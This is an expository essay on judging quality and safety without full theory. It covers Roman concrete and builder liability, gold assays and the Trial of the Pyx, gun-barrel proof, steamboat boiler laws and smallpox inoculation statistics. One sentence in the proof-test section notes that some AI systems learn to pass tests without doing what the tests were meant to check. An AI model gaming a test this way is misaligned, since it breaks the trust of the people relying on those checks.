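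The researchers used microscopes and X-rays to identify what the samples contained, and two other tests to learn how the builders had prepared the lime. In one, they ground the lime for increasing lengths of time and measured how its absorption of infrared light changed. That change depends on how orderly the lime's crystals are. In the other, they measured the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms (isotopes) of carbon and oxygen. Lime that hardens slowly in plenty of water contains more of the heavier isotopes than lime that quickly absorbs carbon dioxide from the air in nearly dry conditions. The researchers also made modern quicklime and slaked lime for comparison.

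| Sample | What the tests indicate |
|---|---|
| Dry heap | Quicklime granules already mixed with volcanic ash |
| Wall under construction | Quicklime, in a mix very similar to the heap |
| Older structural wall | Quicklime |
| Finished buttress | More calcium than the heap, perhaps from added slaked lime |
| Repairs to an existing wall | Lime lumps, with signs of added slaked lime |

The heap is the most persuasive find because dry quicklime would not have been mixed with ash by accident, whereas a white lump in a finished wall could come from a badly burnt stone. But the quicklime in the heap has turned to carbonate since AD 79, so its identification depends on the two tests. Jars of lime elsewhere in the house suggest that the builders also kept slaked lime, probably for repairs and for the plaster under wall paintings.

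One house can't show how common hot mixing was. Vaserman and colleagues point to mixing pits at Augusta Raurica in Switzerland, where other researchers found partly slaked lime and took it as a sign of hot mixing on a larger scale. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined concrete from a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa. They found lime lumps much like those at Privernum but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. Incomplete burning, partial slaking and centuries of contact with air could explain the lumps. They add that once lime has turned completely to carbonate, nobody can tell whether it was added to the mortar as quicklime or slaked lime. Vaserman's isotope test is supposed to distinguish the two, but Zhu's team did not use it, so running it on the latrine concrete would be an obvious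 next step.

The two groups also differ about what holds the concrete together. Zhu and colleagues found that calcite did most of the binding in the latrine, and that the glue from lime and ash contributed less. Admir Masic, the senior researcher behind both the Privernum and the Pompeii work, has a commercial interest in the question. MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* reports that he has started a company, Dmat, to make long-lasting concrete using lessons from Rome.

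Masic suspects readers have misunderstood Vitruvius, who does mention latent heat. Seymour and colleagues note that Vitruvius used one Latin word, *macerata*, for soaking plaster lime and another, *extincta*, for the lime in walls. They suggest the second could mean lime slaked inside the mix. That reading is hard to reconcile with his sentence, in which he tells builders to mix the mortar once the lime is *extincta*. He more likely described one sound method, and builders also used another. He was writing roughly a century before the eruption of Vesuvius, and Vaserman and colleagues allow that he may have recorded only the practice of his own time.

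If so, an inspector who enforced Vitruvius's rule at Pompeii would have rejected good mortar. Without a correct theory of lime, he could not have told which departures from the rule were dangerous.

### What an official could check

Romans do not seem to have expected most walls to last for many centuries. Vitruvius describes how experts valued a soft rubble wall shared by two neighbours. They looked up the original price in the accounts and subtracted one-eightieth for each year since, because they held that such a wall could not last more than eighty years. A wall that had cost 800 sesterces would be worth 500 after thirty years. For a brick wall they subtracted nothing, so long as it still stood plumb. Dubouloz (2022) has studied who these experts were and how they worked.

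Magistrates contracted out the construction of public buildings and inspected the work before accepting it. Attalus' *Latin Inscriptions*, a collection of translations by E. H. Warmington, has many examples. Two magistrates at Pompeii, Gaius Quinctius Valgus and Marcus Porcius, let the contract for a covered theatre and "acceptably completed the work", which translates a Latin verb meaning "to approve". At Ferentinum, two censors stated in an inscription that the concrete foundation of a fortress went 33 feet into the earth. Passers-by could not check the depth, so the claim's reliability depended on measurements taken while the trench was open.

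An inscription about repairs to the Via Caecilia, a road north of Rome, lists the stretches repaired, the contractors and the cost to the public, including 150,000 sesterces for one long section. Ducret (2020), in *The Via Caecilia Inscription*, suggests that the magistrate in charge may have wanted to remind people of his honesty. Anyone who used the road could compare the listed cost with the paving.

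A contract for a wall opposite the temple of Serapis in Puteoli, on the Bay of Naples, is much more detailed. The Center for Epigraphical and Palaeographical Studies' *CIL 10.1781* (2019) dates the contract to 105 BC. The contractor, Gaius Blossius, had to cut a gateway 6 feet wide and 7 feet high, make the mortar with one part in four of slaked lime, and use no stone that weighed more than 15 pounds dry. He also had to name guarantors and pledge land. He would receive half of the 1,500-sesterce price once the pledges were in order, and the other half when the work was finished and approved. The town's current and former chief magistrates decided whether to approve it, voting under oath with at least twenty of them present.

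The magistrates could check most of these terms without any theory of mortar, by measuring the gateway or weighing a stone. The share of lime was harder to check, because they could do it only while the workers were mixing the mortar. Builders took advantage of this. Pliny thought buildings in Rome collapsed mainly because people stole the lime, leaving the stones without proper mortar. Frontinus, who ran Rome's water supply at the end of the first century, wrote that everyone knew the rules for building an aqueduct but few followed them.

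### The buildings that fell

In AD 27 a freedman named Atilius put up a wooden amphitheatre at Fidenae, just outside Rome, for a gladiator show. According to the historian Tacitus, he did not lay its foundations on solid ground or fasten its timbers securely. It collapsed when it was full, and Tacitus counts 50,000 people crushed or maimed. The biographer Suetonius says more than 20,000 died. Both figures may be exaggerated, but this was one of the worst building disasters of the ancient world.

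Smaller collapses were common. In 44 BC Cicero wrote to a friend that two of his shops had fallen down and the others were cracking, so that even the mice had moved out. About 150 years later the poet Juvenal complained that thin props held up much of Rome, and that the landlord's agent would plaster over an old crack and tell the tenants to sleep soundly. According to the geographer Strabo, the emperor Augustus had tried to reduce the danger by banning new buildings taller than 70 feet along public streets.

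Hardly any of these buildings survive, so judging Roman builders by the Pantheon is survivorship bias. Suppose the Romans had put up 100,000 concrete buildings, and 30 percent of those still standing fell or were pulled down each century. Half would be gone in about 200 years. After 1,900 years about 114 would remain, and anyone who looked only at those would conclude that Roman buildings last two millennia.

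*Naturally Derived Cements Learned from the Wisdom of Ancestors* states that Roman constructions last ten to a hundred times as long as modern ones. This compares the Roman structures that survived with ordinary modern ones. It also compares two different kinds of structure. Most modern concrete contains steel bars, which rust, swell and crack it from inside, while Roman concrete had none. "The elephant in the room is steel," the concrete researcher Maria Juenger told Scientific American. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the survival of Roman concrete does not mean it is more durable than modern concrete under all conditions.

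The surviving monuments prove that lime mortar with volcanic ash can last nineteen centuries in Italy, and chemists can sample them to see how the mortar has changed. But we can't learn from these monuments what share of Roman walls lasted, or which part of the recipe made them last. Thick walls, firm ground and regular repairs may have mattered more than the recipe. To find out whether lime lumps keep a building standing, researchers would need mortar from Roman buildings that fell early. If that mortar had just as many lumps, the lumps would not explain why the other buildings survived.

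### What liability can do without theory

Liability puts the risk on the builder, who knows things about the wall that the official who accepts it does not, such as how much lime went in and whether the workers hurried. Suppose Blossius could have saved 100 sesterces by skimping on lime, but would have lost the 750 still owed to him if the magistrates caught him. Cheating would have been profitable only if his chance of being caught was below about 13 percent. The magistrates did not need to know why lime matters, as long as they had some way to find out that the wall had too little.

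Roman jurists held that a builder who took on a job for a single price bore the risk until the client approved the work. A law of AD 385, which survives in the Theodosian Code and in Justinian's, made anyone who had charge of a public building, or had received money to build it, liable for fifteen years after completion. If a defect appeared in that time, he or his heirs had to pay for the repairs, unless an accident had caused it.

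Fifteen years is long enough to expose a wall with half its lime missing. But it is less than a fifth of the eighty years that Vitruvius's valuers allowed for a rubble wall, so a builder had little to fear from a defect that took a generation to appear. If he did not know about the defect, liability could make him more careful, but he still would not know what to be careful about. It might also have kept him to familiar methods, since he would have to pay if a new one failed.

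Liability also depends on the maker having enough money to pay. The Senate banished Atilius after the disaster at Fidenae, but this did nothing for the victims. It then barred anyone with a fortune under 400,000 sesterces from putting on a gladiator show, and banned building amphitheatres on ground that had not been proven firm. The first rule kept out people with little to lose, but a fortune of 400,000 sesterces could not have paid for another Fidenae. Divided among 50,000 casualties, it comes to 8 sesterces each, about three days' pay for a legionary. When the possible harm is so much larger than the maker's fortune, the threat of having to pay adds little deterrence, so the rule about the ground was probably more useful.

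Applying the exception for accidents still required the missing theory, because someone had to say why a structure had failed. The jurist Paul considered a water channel that collapsed before the client had approved it. He wrote that the client bore the loss if the ground was at fault, and the builder bore it if the work was at fault. If an earthquake brought down a public hall in its twelfth year, the builder's heirs would blame the earthquake and the town would blame the mortar. A judge who did not know what makes mortar fail would have trouble deciding between them.

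## Testing each piece before use: metals, gun barrels and boilers

Smaller and cheaper things are easier to test than a public hall, which no magistrate could have tried against an earthquake before accepting it. Goldsmiths compared a ring with metal of known purity, and gunmakers fired each new barrel with more powder than its owner would normally use. They could do this without chemistry, a theory of why metal breaks, or trust in the maker, who might have put copper in the gold or hidden a bad weld. The main purpose of the tests was often to catch such makers.

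### The touchstone and the cupel

An *assay* is a test of what a metal contains, usually done on a sample. The quickest assay for gold uses a touchstone, a dark, fine-grained stone. The tester rubs the object on the stone to leave a streak, makes more streaks beside it with needles of known purity, and looks for the closest match in colour. According to *Encyclopedia of Money* (2015), the Goldsmiths' Company, a London guild, kept 24 gold needles, one for each carat. A carat is one part in 24, so pure gold is 24 carats. A drop of nitric acid with a little hydrochloric acid makes the comparison sharper, because it attacks copper and other base metals faster than gold. According to 911Metallurgist's *Touchstone Gold Tester*, this method is accurate to within one carat.

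A goldsmith could live on the profit from selling 21-carat metal as 22-carat. He would keep an ounce of gold out of every 24 ounces he sold, and a touchstone test might not detect the fraud. The test is even less useful for silver, because a good deal of copper hardly changes the colour of the streak.

Cupellation is much more accurate, and London's Tower mint was using it by the fifteenth century. The Assay Office's *Understanding Fire Assay* describes the modern version. The assayer cuts a small sample from the object, weighs it on a sensitive balance, and adds lead, plus silver if the object is gold. The assayer then heats the sample in a furnace, in a small porous cup called a cupel. The molten lead reacts with oxygen to form litharge (lead oxide), which dissolves any base metals, as the Historical Metallurgy Society's *Precious metal refining* explains. The cupel absorbs the litharge,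 leaving a bead of gold and silver. The assayer dissolves the silver in nitric acid and weighs the remaining gold. If a 500-milligram sample leaves 458 milligrams of gold, the metal was 91.6 percent gold, or 22 carats.

Assayers got reliable weights for hundreds of years without knowing what litharge was. Chemists worked out only in the late eighteenth century that metals heated in air combine with oxygen.

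Cupellation destroys the metal it tests, so the assayer can use only a little of it. According to the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica, assayers judged the purity of a whole piece of gold or silver plate from a few troy grains, each about 65 milligrams. A maker who knew where the assayer would scrape could put good metal there and worse metal elsewhere. Samples from one batch are also a poor guide to the next if the raw material changes, as steelmakers later discovered.

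### The Trial of the Pyx

A mint can make a large profit by putting slightly too little gold or silver in its coins. In England, people from outside the Mint have checked its coins since at least 1282, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *Trial of the Pyx*. Throughout the year, the Mint puts coins from every batch into sealed bags of 50 and locks the bags in boxes called pyxes. The total is now usually more than 50,000 coins, according to Assay Office London.

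Officials then take the boxes to Goldsmiths' Hall, where members of the Goldsmiths' Company sit as the jury of a formal court. According to the Royal Mint, each juror picks a coin at random from each packet. The Company's assayers have two months to test the selected coins against trial plates, pieces of metal that serve as the standard. *The Trial of the Pyx*, from the Goldsmiths' Company, adds that a separate government office keeps the plates, so neither the Mint nor the jury can quietly change the standard.

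The jury can catch a good deal of cheating with few assays. Suppose a dishonest mint master debased one batch in fifty, and the jury assayed 100 coins from different batches. The chance that every coin would be good is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent, so the jury would catch him 87 percent of the time. If he debased one batch in twenty, it would catch him more than 99 percent of the time.

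This calculation assumes that the boxes hold a fair sample, but the coins go into them at the Mint. If a mint master could replace the bad coins with good ones before anyone sealed the bags, an independent jury could assay all 50,000 and still find nothing wrong.

Gold coins are easier to test than gun barrels because the buyer wants gold and the assay measures gold. If the samples are chosen honestly, the maker can pass only by putting the gold in, and it will still be there in a century. The buyer of a gun wants the barrel to hold every time he fires it, which nobody can measure on the day of the sale.

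### Gun barrels

Gunmakers therefore used a *proof test*: they loaded a finished piece more heavily than its intended use required and accepted it if it survived. In 1637 a royal charter set up the London Gunmakers' Company, with power over all gunmakers in London and within ten miles of it. The Company tested their barrels and stamped its mark, a crowned GP and V, on those that passed.

Firearms History's *Testing Firearms Proof Test II* (2011), which draws on a 1910 gunmaking manual, describes two stages of gun testing. In provisional proof, testers fired many bare barrels together and stamped the ones without visible flaws. In definitive proof, they fired each gun separately with its firing mechanism attached, by pulling a thin thread from outside the room. Weak barrels burst or bulged, and testers returned the bulged ones to the maker for correction. The second firing was necessary because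 the maker filed the barrel and fitted the other parts after the first, and because the mechanism could fail even if the barrel was sound.

Some gunmakers needed supervision. The Firearms Technology Museum quotes an eighteenth-century complaint that more than half of certain cheap guns were sure to burst in the hands of the first person to fire them. The writer thought one more shilling per gun would pay for proper boring and finishing, and he wanted Parliament to make the manufacturers pay for a proof master. "More than half" is probably an exaggeration, but a maker who saved a shilling on each gun and never met the buyer had little reason to be careful.

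A proof house that wanted to please makers could use weak powder and pass almost any barrel. The *Firearms Act, 1815* therefore required the London proof house to use powder of the same quality as the government's own arms office, and to measure its powder charges by a set scale. It also made it an offence to build a gun around an unproved barrel. But proof marks were valuable enough that people forged them, and in the *Gun Barrel Proof Act 1868* Parliament conceded that earlier law had failed to stop this.

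Research Press' *English Provincial Makers Marks* (2024) says it is arguable whether the Gunmakers' Company introduced proof mainly to protect the public or to protect London gunmakers. The Company's testers were independent of the individual maker but not of the trade. They had good reason to reject a barrel that might embarrass all London gunmakers, and perhaps also to be hard on competitors.

### What a proof test catches

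To see how much a proof test can do, suppose a workshop makes pieces whose strengths follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Each piece has to carry a load of 60 in use, and the workshop tests it beforehand at a proof load of 80.

| | No proof test | Proof test at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces rejected before use | none | 9% |
| Pieces in use that fail at 60 when new | 0.4% | none |
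| Pieces in use that fail at 60 after losing 30% of their strength | 17% | 9% |

Out of 1,000 new pieces, the tester breaks or rejects about 91, of which 4 would have failed in use and 87 would have carried the load. This is worthwhile if a failure could take off the owner's hand, while a rejected piece only wastes some iron. Real workshops may do better, because the weakest pieces often have a distinct fault, such as a bad weld, that makes them break far below the proof load. The tester can then find them without rejecting many sound pieces.

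A piece that only just passed the test at 80 can lose up to a quarter of its strength and still carry the load of 60. In the bottom row, every piece loses 30 percent, so accepted pieces that started between 80 and about 86 can no longer carry the load. They make up about 8 percent of all pieces made and 9 percent of those the tester accepted.

The test can also cause such a loss. A piece with a strength of 84 would have been safe to use without testing. If it survives the proof load but develops a hidden crack that reduces its strength by 30 percent, its strength falls below 59 and it fails on first use. A bulged barrel shows that proof firing can strain metal permanently, and smaller damage may be impossible to see.

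Passing a proof test shows only that a piece held a particular load on the day it was tested. To judge whether it will hold in use, a buyer also has to know how it will age, what loads it will bear, and whether the maker built it to last or only to pass the test. Some AI systems similarly learn to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

### Why boilers exploded

In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended testing steamboat boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on the western rivers in the three decades from 1816, and 45 in the rest of the country.

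Many people doubted that ordinary steam pressure could cause such destruction, so it wasn't obvious that a pressure test would help. One theory held that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Another held that water reaching an overheated plate turned at once into steam at enormous pressure. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. If any of these theories had been right, a boiler that passed a strict pressure test might still have exploded soon afterward.

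The Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for promoting the mechanical arts, tested these ideas between 1831 and 1836. The US Treasury paid for the work, which cost an estimated $1,500. The researchers built a glass boiler 14 inches long, to watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. Injecting water into a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. They also showed that the water did not split into explosive gases. In an abandoned quarry, they slowly fed steam into test boilers until the boilers burst, which proved that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to burst one. A second team measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

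These results gave people good reason to pressure-test boilers, since they showed that a boiler could burst simply because the steam pushed harder than the metal could bear. The explosion is violent because water under pressure stays liquid well above its usual boiling point, and when the boiler tears, part of the water turns to steam and keeps pushing the pieces apart. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, the engineer Edward Bindon Marten compared the effect of each cubic foot of water in a boiler at 60 pounds of pressure to that of a pound of gunpowder.

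The findings spread slowly. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the Institute's study had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and that a government report with long extracts from it reached 10,000 copies in 1849. As late as 1866, a jury in Leicester blamed an explosion on gases from decomposed steam, though Marten thought the cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

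### The law of 1852

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, his only income from the job. The law set no criteria for judging a boiler, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of this law on explosions.

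The U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law in August 1852. Inspectors, whom the government now paid, had to fill each passenger steamer's boilers with water and pressurize them before first use and once a year after that. Water is safer than steam for this test because it hardly expands when a boiler gives way. The standard was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate at least a quarter inch thick. It was allowed to work at 110 pounds per square inch after passing a test at 165. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with that of this boiler.

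The ratio of test pressure to working pressure determines how much strength a boiler can lose before it becomes dangerous. A British parliamentary committee had recommended a much higher ratio in 1817.

| Rule | Test pressure divided by working pressure | Loss of strength that would burst a boiler that had only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1852, low-pressure boilers | 1.33 | 25% |
| US law of 1852, high-pressure boilers | 1.5 | 33% |
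| British committee, 1817 | 3 | 67% |

Congress also guarded against cheating. Manufacturers had to stamp each boiler plate with their name and the quality of the iron, and a false stamp could bring a $500 fine and two years in prison. Crews sometimes weighted down the safety valve to get more pressure, so inspectors could put one valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately pushed the pressure above the certified limit faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

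By Langlois and colleagues' figures, explosions on the western rivers fell from an average of 8.2 per billion person-miles in 1848–1852 to 2.3 in 1853–1860, and deaths fell from about 105 to 28. This doesn't seem to be just the improvement that usually follows a terrible year, when laws tend to be passed, because 1852 was fairly ordinary compared with the years just before it.

However, the explosion rate had already fallen by four-fifths before the law, from about 44 per billion person-miles in 1825–1829. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier pattern forward and got an average of about 6.4 for 1853–1860, nearly three times the actual rate. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 3.7 and an actual rate of 2.2.

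The law probably saved lives, according to the projection, though this depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Around 1850, boats were also adopting glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends, and pumps that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues checked whether the drop had started in 1848 or 1850 instead, and found no significant shift in either year. They especially credit the pressure tests. But the same law also brought in licensed engineers, locked valves and stamped plates, and the study's figures cannot separate the effects of these measures.

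### What the pressure test missed

Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company, collected records of 1,046 explosions that occurred between 1800 and 1866 and killed 4,076 people in total. He warned that many of the causes in his records were probably wrong.

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn or corroded boiler | 145 |
| Too much pressure, often from a blocked or overweighted safety valve | 137 |
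| Faulty construction or neglected repair | 125 |
| Collapse of an internal tube | 119 |
| Low water, scale or bad setting | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |
| Unknown | 397 |

Testing a boiler once, before its first use, could have prevented at most the explosions from faulty construction and collapsed tubes, which were 244 of the 649 explosions with a known cause, or 38 percent. Most of the rest resulted from what happened to the boiler after the test.

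Yearly tests should catch some corrosion, but Marten knew of dangerously corroded old boilers that had withstood twice their working pressure without visible harm. Some damage also developed too quickly for a yearly test to catch. A boiler at Dudley exploded in 1864 after six weeks without cleaning. Scale had built up three inches deep on the bottom and kept the water from cooling the plate, which had softened, bulged and thinned from half an inch to about a sixteenth. A cold-water test could not have shown how the plate would behave over a fire.

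Marten preferred frequent examination of every part, inside and out. His company sold this service, so he had an interest in recommending it, but his cases support him. Examination could also fail, because somebody had to judge how much corrosion was too much. At Aberaman in Wales, people watched two boilers corrode for years and thought them safe until both exploded at the same time in 1864.

Insurers and owners' associations turned regular inspection into a business. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers, began in 1854 and was probably Britain's first boiler inspection authority, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users' Association Registers of Explosions*. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started work in 1866. The engineering handbook *Steam* reports that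 by January 1888 the company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects. An insurer has to pay if it misses a serious defect, so it has a better incentive than the inspector of 1838 had, who depended on the boat owner for his $5.

The number of defects inspectors found doesn't show how many explosions they prevented. In an 1879 House of Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *Boiler Explosions Resolution*, one speaker called the results of the voluntary associations "very significant and encouraging". But owners who paid for inspection may have looked after their boilers better than other owners, so a lower explosion rate among members might not be due entirely to the inspectors.

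Inspectors' experience also led engineers to ask for common rules about how to build a boiler. In January 1903, a committee of American boiler manufacturers took a plan for rewriting the federal rules to the supervising inspectors (Meier, 1903, *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first general boiler code in 1915.

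A pressure test also covers only the kinds of load the tester has thought of. Early engines used steam at such low pressure that the pressure inside the boiler sometimes fell below that of the air outside, and the atmosphere crushed many boilers. Makers then fitted a valve to let air in, but a boiler near Bury in Lancashire was still crushed this way in 1865. A test that pushed outward on the plates would not have revealed this weakness.

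## Counting outcomes: smallpox inoculation and how many trials are enough

An inspector can test a boiler by filling it with water under pressure, but a doctor can't test a dangerous treatment on a patient without giving it. The evidence has to come from other people who have had the treatment, and someone has to decide how many of them are enough. In the 1720s, doctors in England and Boston made one of the first attempts to settle such a question by counting deaths, in their case for smallpox inoculation.

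The inoculator took matter from a smallpox sore and put it into a small cut on a healthy person's arm or leg. About eight days later the person usually came down with smallpox, most often a mild case, and after recovering seemed to be protected for life. Vaccination, which uses cowpox instead, came at the end of the century.

### Reports from Constantinople and Africa

In the early 1700s, smallpox caused about one death in ten in affected parts of England, and sometimes one in five. In 1713 the physician Emmanuel Timonius described inoculation in a letter to the Royal Society of London. He wrote that Circassians and Georgians had brought it to Constantinople about forty years earlier. He reported that thousands of people had been inoculated in the previous eight years and none had died, whereas ordinary smallpox killed half of those who caught it. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, whose husband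 was at the British embassy in Constantinople, wrote home in 1717 that old women performed the inoculations every autumn, using a large needle and a nutshell full of smallpox matter.

In Boston, the minister Cotton Mather learned of smallpox inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave. History Cooperative quotes Mather's letter, in which Onesimus describes an operation that had given him "something of the Small-Pox" and would protect him from it forever.

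None of these reports explained why smallpox taken through a cut was milder than smallpox caught from another person. London's doctors had a theory of the disease, and it counted against inoculation. According to Nakayama (2023), they followed Thomas Sydenham, who had taught in the previous century that the sores were the body's way of getting rid of harmful matter. If he was right, it made no sense to put that matter into a healthy person.

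### Six prisoners

Caroline, Princess of Wales, was interested in inoculating her daughters but unsure it was safe. She persuaded George I to offer pardons to condemned prisoners in London's Newgate prison if they volunteered for inoculation. In 1721 the surgeon Charles Maitland inoculated three men and three women. All six survived and went free. One of the women then nursed a child with smallpox and shared the child's bed for six weeks without falling ill.

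To see how much evidence six survivors provide, suppose a procedure kills a fraction *p* of the people who undergo it. Each person survives with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* people all survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a survey of northern English towns the following year, natural smallpox killed 18.7 percent of those who caught it. If inoculation had been just as deadly, the probability that all six people in the Newgate trial would survive would still have been 0.813⁶, or 29 percent.

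The same formula gives an upper bound on the death rate. We look for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* survivors would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For six survivors the bound is 39 percent. When *n* is large the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations with no complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). Above about 30 trials, the rule matches the exact answer to the nearest percentage point (*The First Positive*, 2022).

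| Survivors in a row | 95% upper bound on the death rate | 3/*n* | Chance that a procedure as deadly as natural smallpox would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 29% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 61 | 4.8% | 4.9% | about 1 in 300,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | practically none |

The 39 percent bound is a worst case rather than an estimate. A parent who took it to be the risk of inoculation would have refused, since natural smallpox killed far fewer than that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions to be cautious, and recommends using all the available information. A parent in 1721 could also have considered the reports from Constantinople.

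If those reports were accurate, they were much better evidence than the results from the prisoners. Even one thousand inoculations without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 0.3 percent. But in later English counts about 2 percent of patients died, and at that rate the chance of a thousand survivors in a row is about two in a billion. Either the inoculators of Constantinople were much better at choosing and treating patients, or Timonius had not heard about the deaths. Nobody can now check, because a historian consulted for the James Lind Library's account of inoculation knew of no Ottoman figures on deaths after the operation.

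### Counting deaths in Yorkshire and Boston

Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, Yorkshire, began inoculating people against smallpox in December 1721, during an epidemic. According to the James Lind Library's *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments*, he was frustrated that he had no effective treatment for the disease. He collected figures on natural smallpox from towns in the region. By late 1722 he could report 636 deaths among 3,405 people with natural smallpox and none among the 61 people inoculated in the area.

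This was enough to rule out that inoculation was as deadly as natural smallpox, but not to show that it was harmless. If inoculation killed 2 percent of patients, there would still be a 29 percent chance that 61 in a row would survive. A 14-month-old girl died after Nettleton inoculated her in June 1723. He doubted that smallpox had killed her but conceded the point to avoid a dispute, so his record became one death among 74 people who had taken smallpox by inoculation. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate is roughly 4.7/*n*, so his bound rose from 4.8 percent to about 6 percent, even though he had treated more people.

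When smallpox broke out in Boston in 1721, Mather persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to try inoculation. Boylston inoculated 247 people over two years, and 6 of them (2.4 percent) died. In the same epidemic, 5,742 Bostonians caught smallpox naturally, and 841 of them (14.6 percent) died.

### How Jurin made the count hard to dispute

James Jurin, a physician, mathematician and secretary of the Royal Society, collected such figures from across Britain. He advertised for reports, and at least 129 letters arrived between 1722 and 1729. He asked inoculators to report every case, with the patient's name and age, the method, whether smallpox followed and when, and whether the patient lived. He kept the originals and invited doubters to read them.

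The pathologist Art Boylston points out in *Smallpox inoculation* that death was a good outcome to count because doctors could dispute how severe a case had been but not whether the patient had died. They could still dispute the cause. Jurin reported in *An Account of the Success of Inoculating the Small Pox* that inoculators in Britain had treated 474 people by the end of 1723. Of these, 440 got smallpox, 5 had an imperfect case, and 29 showed no clear effect. He listed nine deaths, including every death that supporters or opponents suspected inoculation had caused.

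Several of the nine were doubtful. Francis Bacon, aged 17, had two inoculations that did not take, and died about three months after the second from a fever like others he had suffered before. Five-year-old Mary Waller broke out in sores on the sixth day instead of the usual ninth. She had been near a maid with smallpox, and may have caught it from her before the operation. Jurin printed the doctors' accounts and let readers strike off the deaths they thought unfair to count:

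| Deaths attributed to inoculation | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 49 |
| 6 | 1 in 73 |
| 3 | 1 in 147 |
| 1 | 1 in 440 |

Natural smallpox killed about 1 in 6 of the people who caught it, so readers could assume the worst about every disputed case and still find inoculation much safer. Jurin's count was probably biased against inoculation. He included Miss Rolt, a nine-year-old who died worn out by fever and boils nine weeks after her inoculation, among the inoculation deaths. People also died of such after-effects weeks after natural smallpox, but the official lists of deaths often recorded them under other diseases.

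Jurin still depended on inoculators to tell him about their failures. One correspondent thought successes were more likely to go unreported, because everyone talked about a mishap while many successes were "buryed in silence". The final tally, which John Gaspar Scheuchzer published in 1729, had 17 suspected deaths among 845 people who got smallpox from inoculation, or 2.0 percent. Natural smallpox had killed 3,008 of 18,229, or 16.5 percent. Inoculators would have had to hide more than a hundred deaths for the two rates to be equal.

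These figures compare people who already have smallpox. A healthy person deciding about inoculation might never catch it, so Jurin also used London's burial records to estimate that smallpox killed one in fourteen of all children born. Many infants died of other causes before they could catch it. Bird writes in an article for the James Lind Library that Jurin left these infants out and got a lifetime risk of dying from smallpox of almost 12 percent for everyone else. That was about six times the risk of dying from inoculation.

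Lasting protection was harder to establish. Several inoculated people deliberately nursed smallpox patients or slept beside them, and Jurin knew of nobody who had caught the disease after a successful inoculation. Two Yorkshire children whose inoculations had failed caught it in a later epidemic. Nettleton wrote that most of his successful cases had been just as exposed but had not caught it, which made the two children a tiny, accidental comparison group. But neither Jurin nor Scheuchzer followed patients for many years or knew how often they were exposed to the disease.

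The tables also left out harm to other people. An inoculated person had real smallpox and could pass it on. Critics noted that smallpox deaths in London had risen from 2,167 in 1722 to 3,271 in 1723. Jurin answered that only 68 people there were inoculated in 1723, while roughly 20,000 caught the disease naturally. These figures make it unlikely that inoculation caused the whole rise, but they don't show how many people caught smallpox from those 68, or from the people they infected.

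### Massey's objection

Isaac Massey, apothecary to Christ's Hospital in London, accepted much of Jurin's arithmetic but thought the comparison was unfair. Inoculated people were mostly well off, healthy and carefully nursed. He believed that more than half of those who died of smallpox in London were "of the helpless Sort", and that with equal care natural smallpox would kill no more than 1 in 40. He wrote that for a just comparison the patients' circumstances should be "as near as may be on a Par".

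This is confounding, and Jurin's own advice made it worse. He told doctors to inoculate only healthy people, and one objection he thought inoculators might raise to his count was that three of the nine dead had already been unhealthy. If Massey's figure of 1 in 40 was right, inoculation had almost no advantage. Natural smallpox would have killed about 21 of Scheuchzer's 845 patients, and people blamed inoculation for the deaths of 17.

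Massey had no count to support his 1 in 40, and Jurin's figures make it look too low. Jurin's 1724 table covers natural smallpox in twenty places, from Salisbury to Leeds, with death rates from 10 to 28 percent. Each place must have had some healthy, well-nursed patients, but averages for whole towns don't show how those patients fared.

The Boston figures are a better answer. Jurin noted that inoculators in New England took patients without regard to their health, yet Boylston's patients died at a sixth of the rate of other Bostonians in the same epidemic. But his patients had chosen inoculation, and may have been richer or better nursed than their neighbours.

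Benjamin Franklin published figures from a later Boston epidemic, in 1753 or 1754, that separate white from black patients:

| | Died of natural smallpox | Died after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| White Bostonians | 452 of 5,059 (8.9%) | 23 of 1,974 (1.2%) |
| Black Bostonians | 62 of 485 (12.8%) | 7 of 139 (5.0%) |

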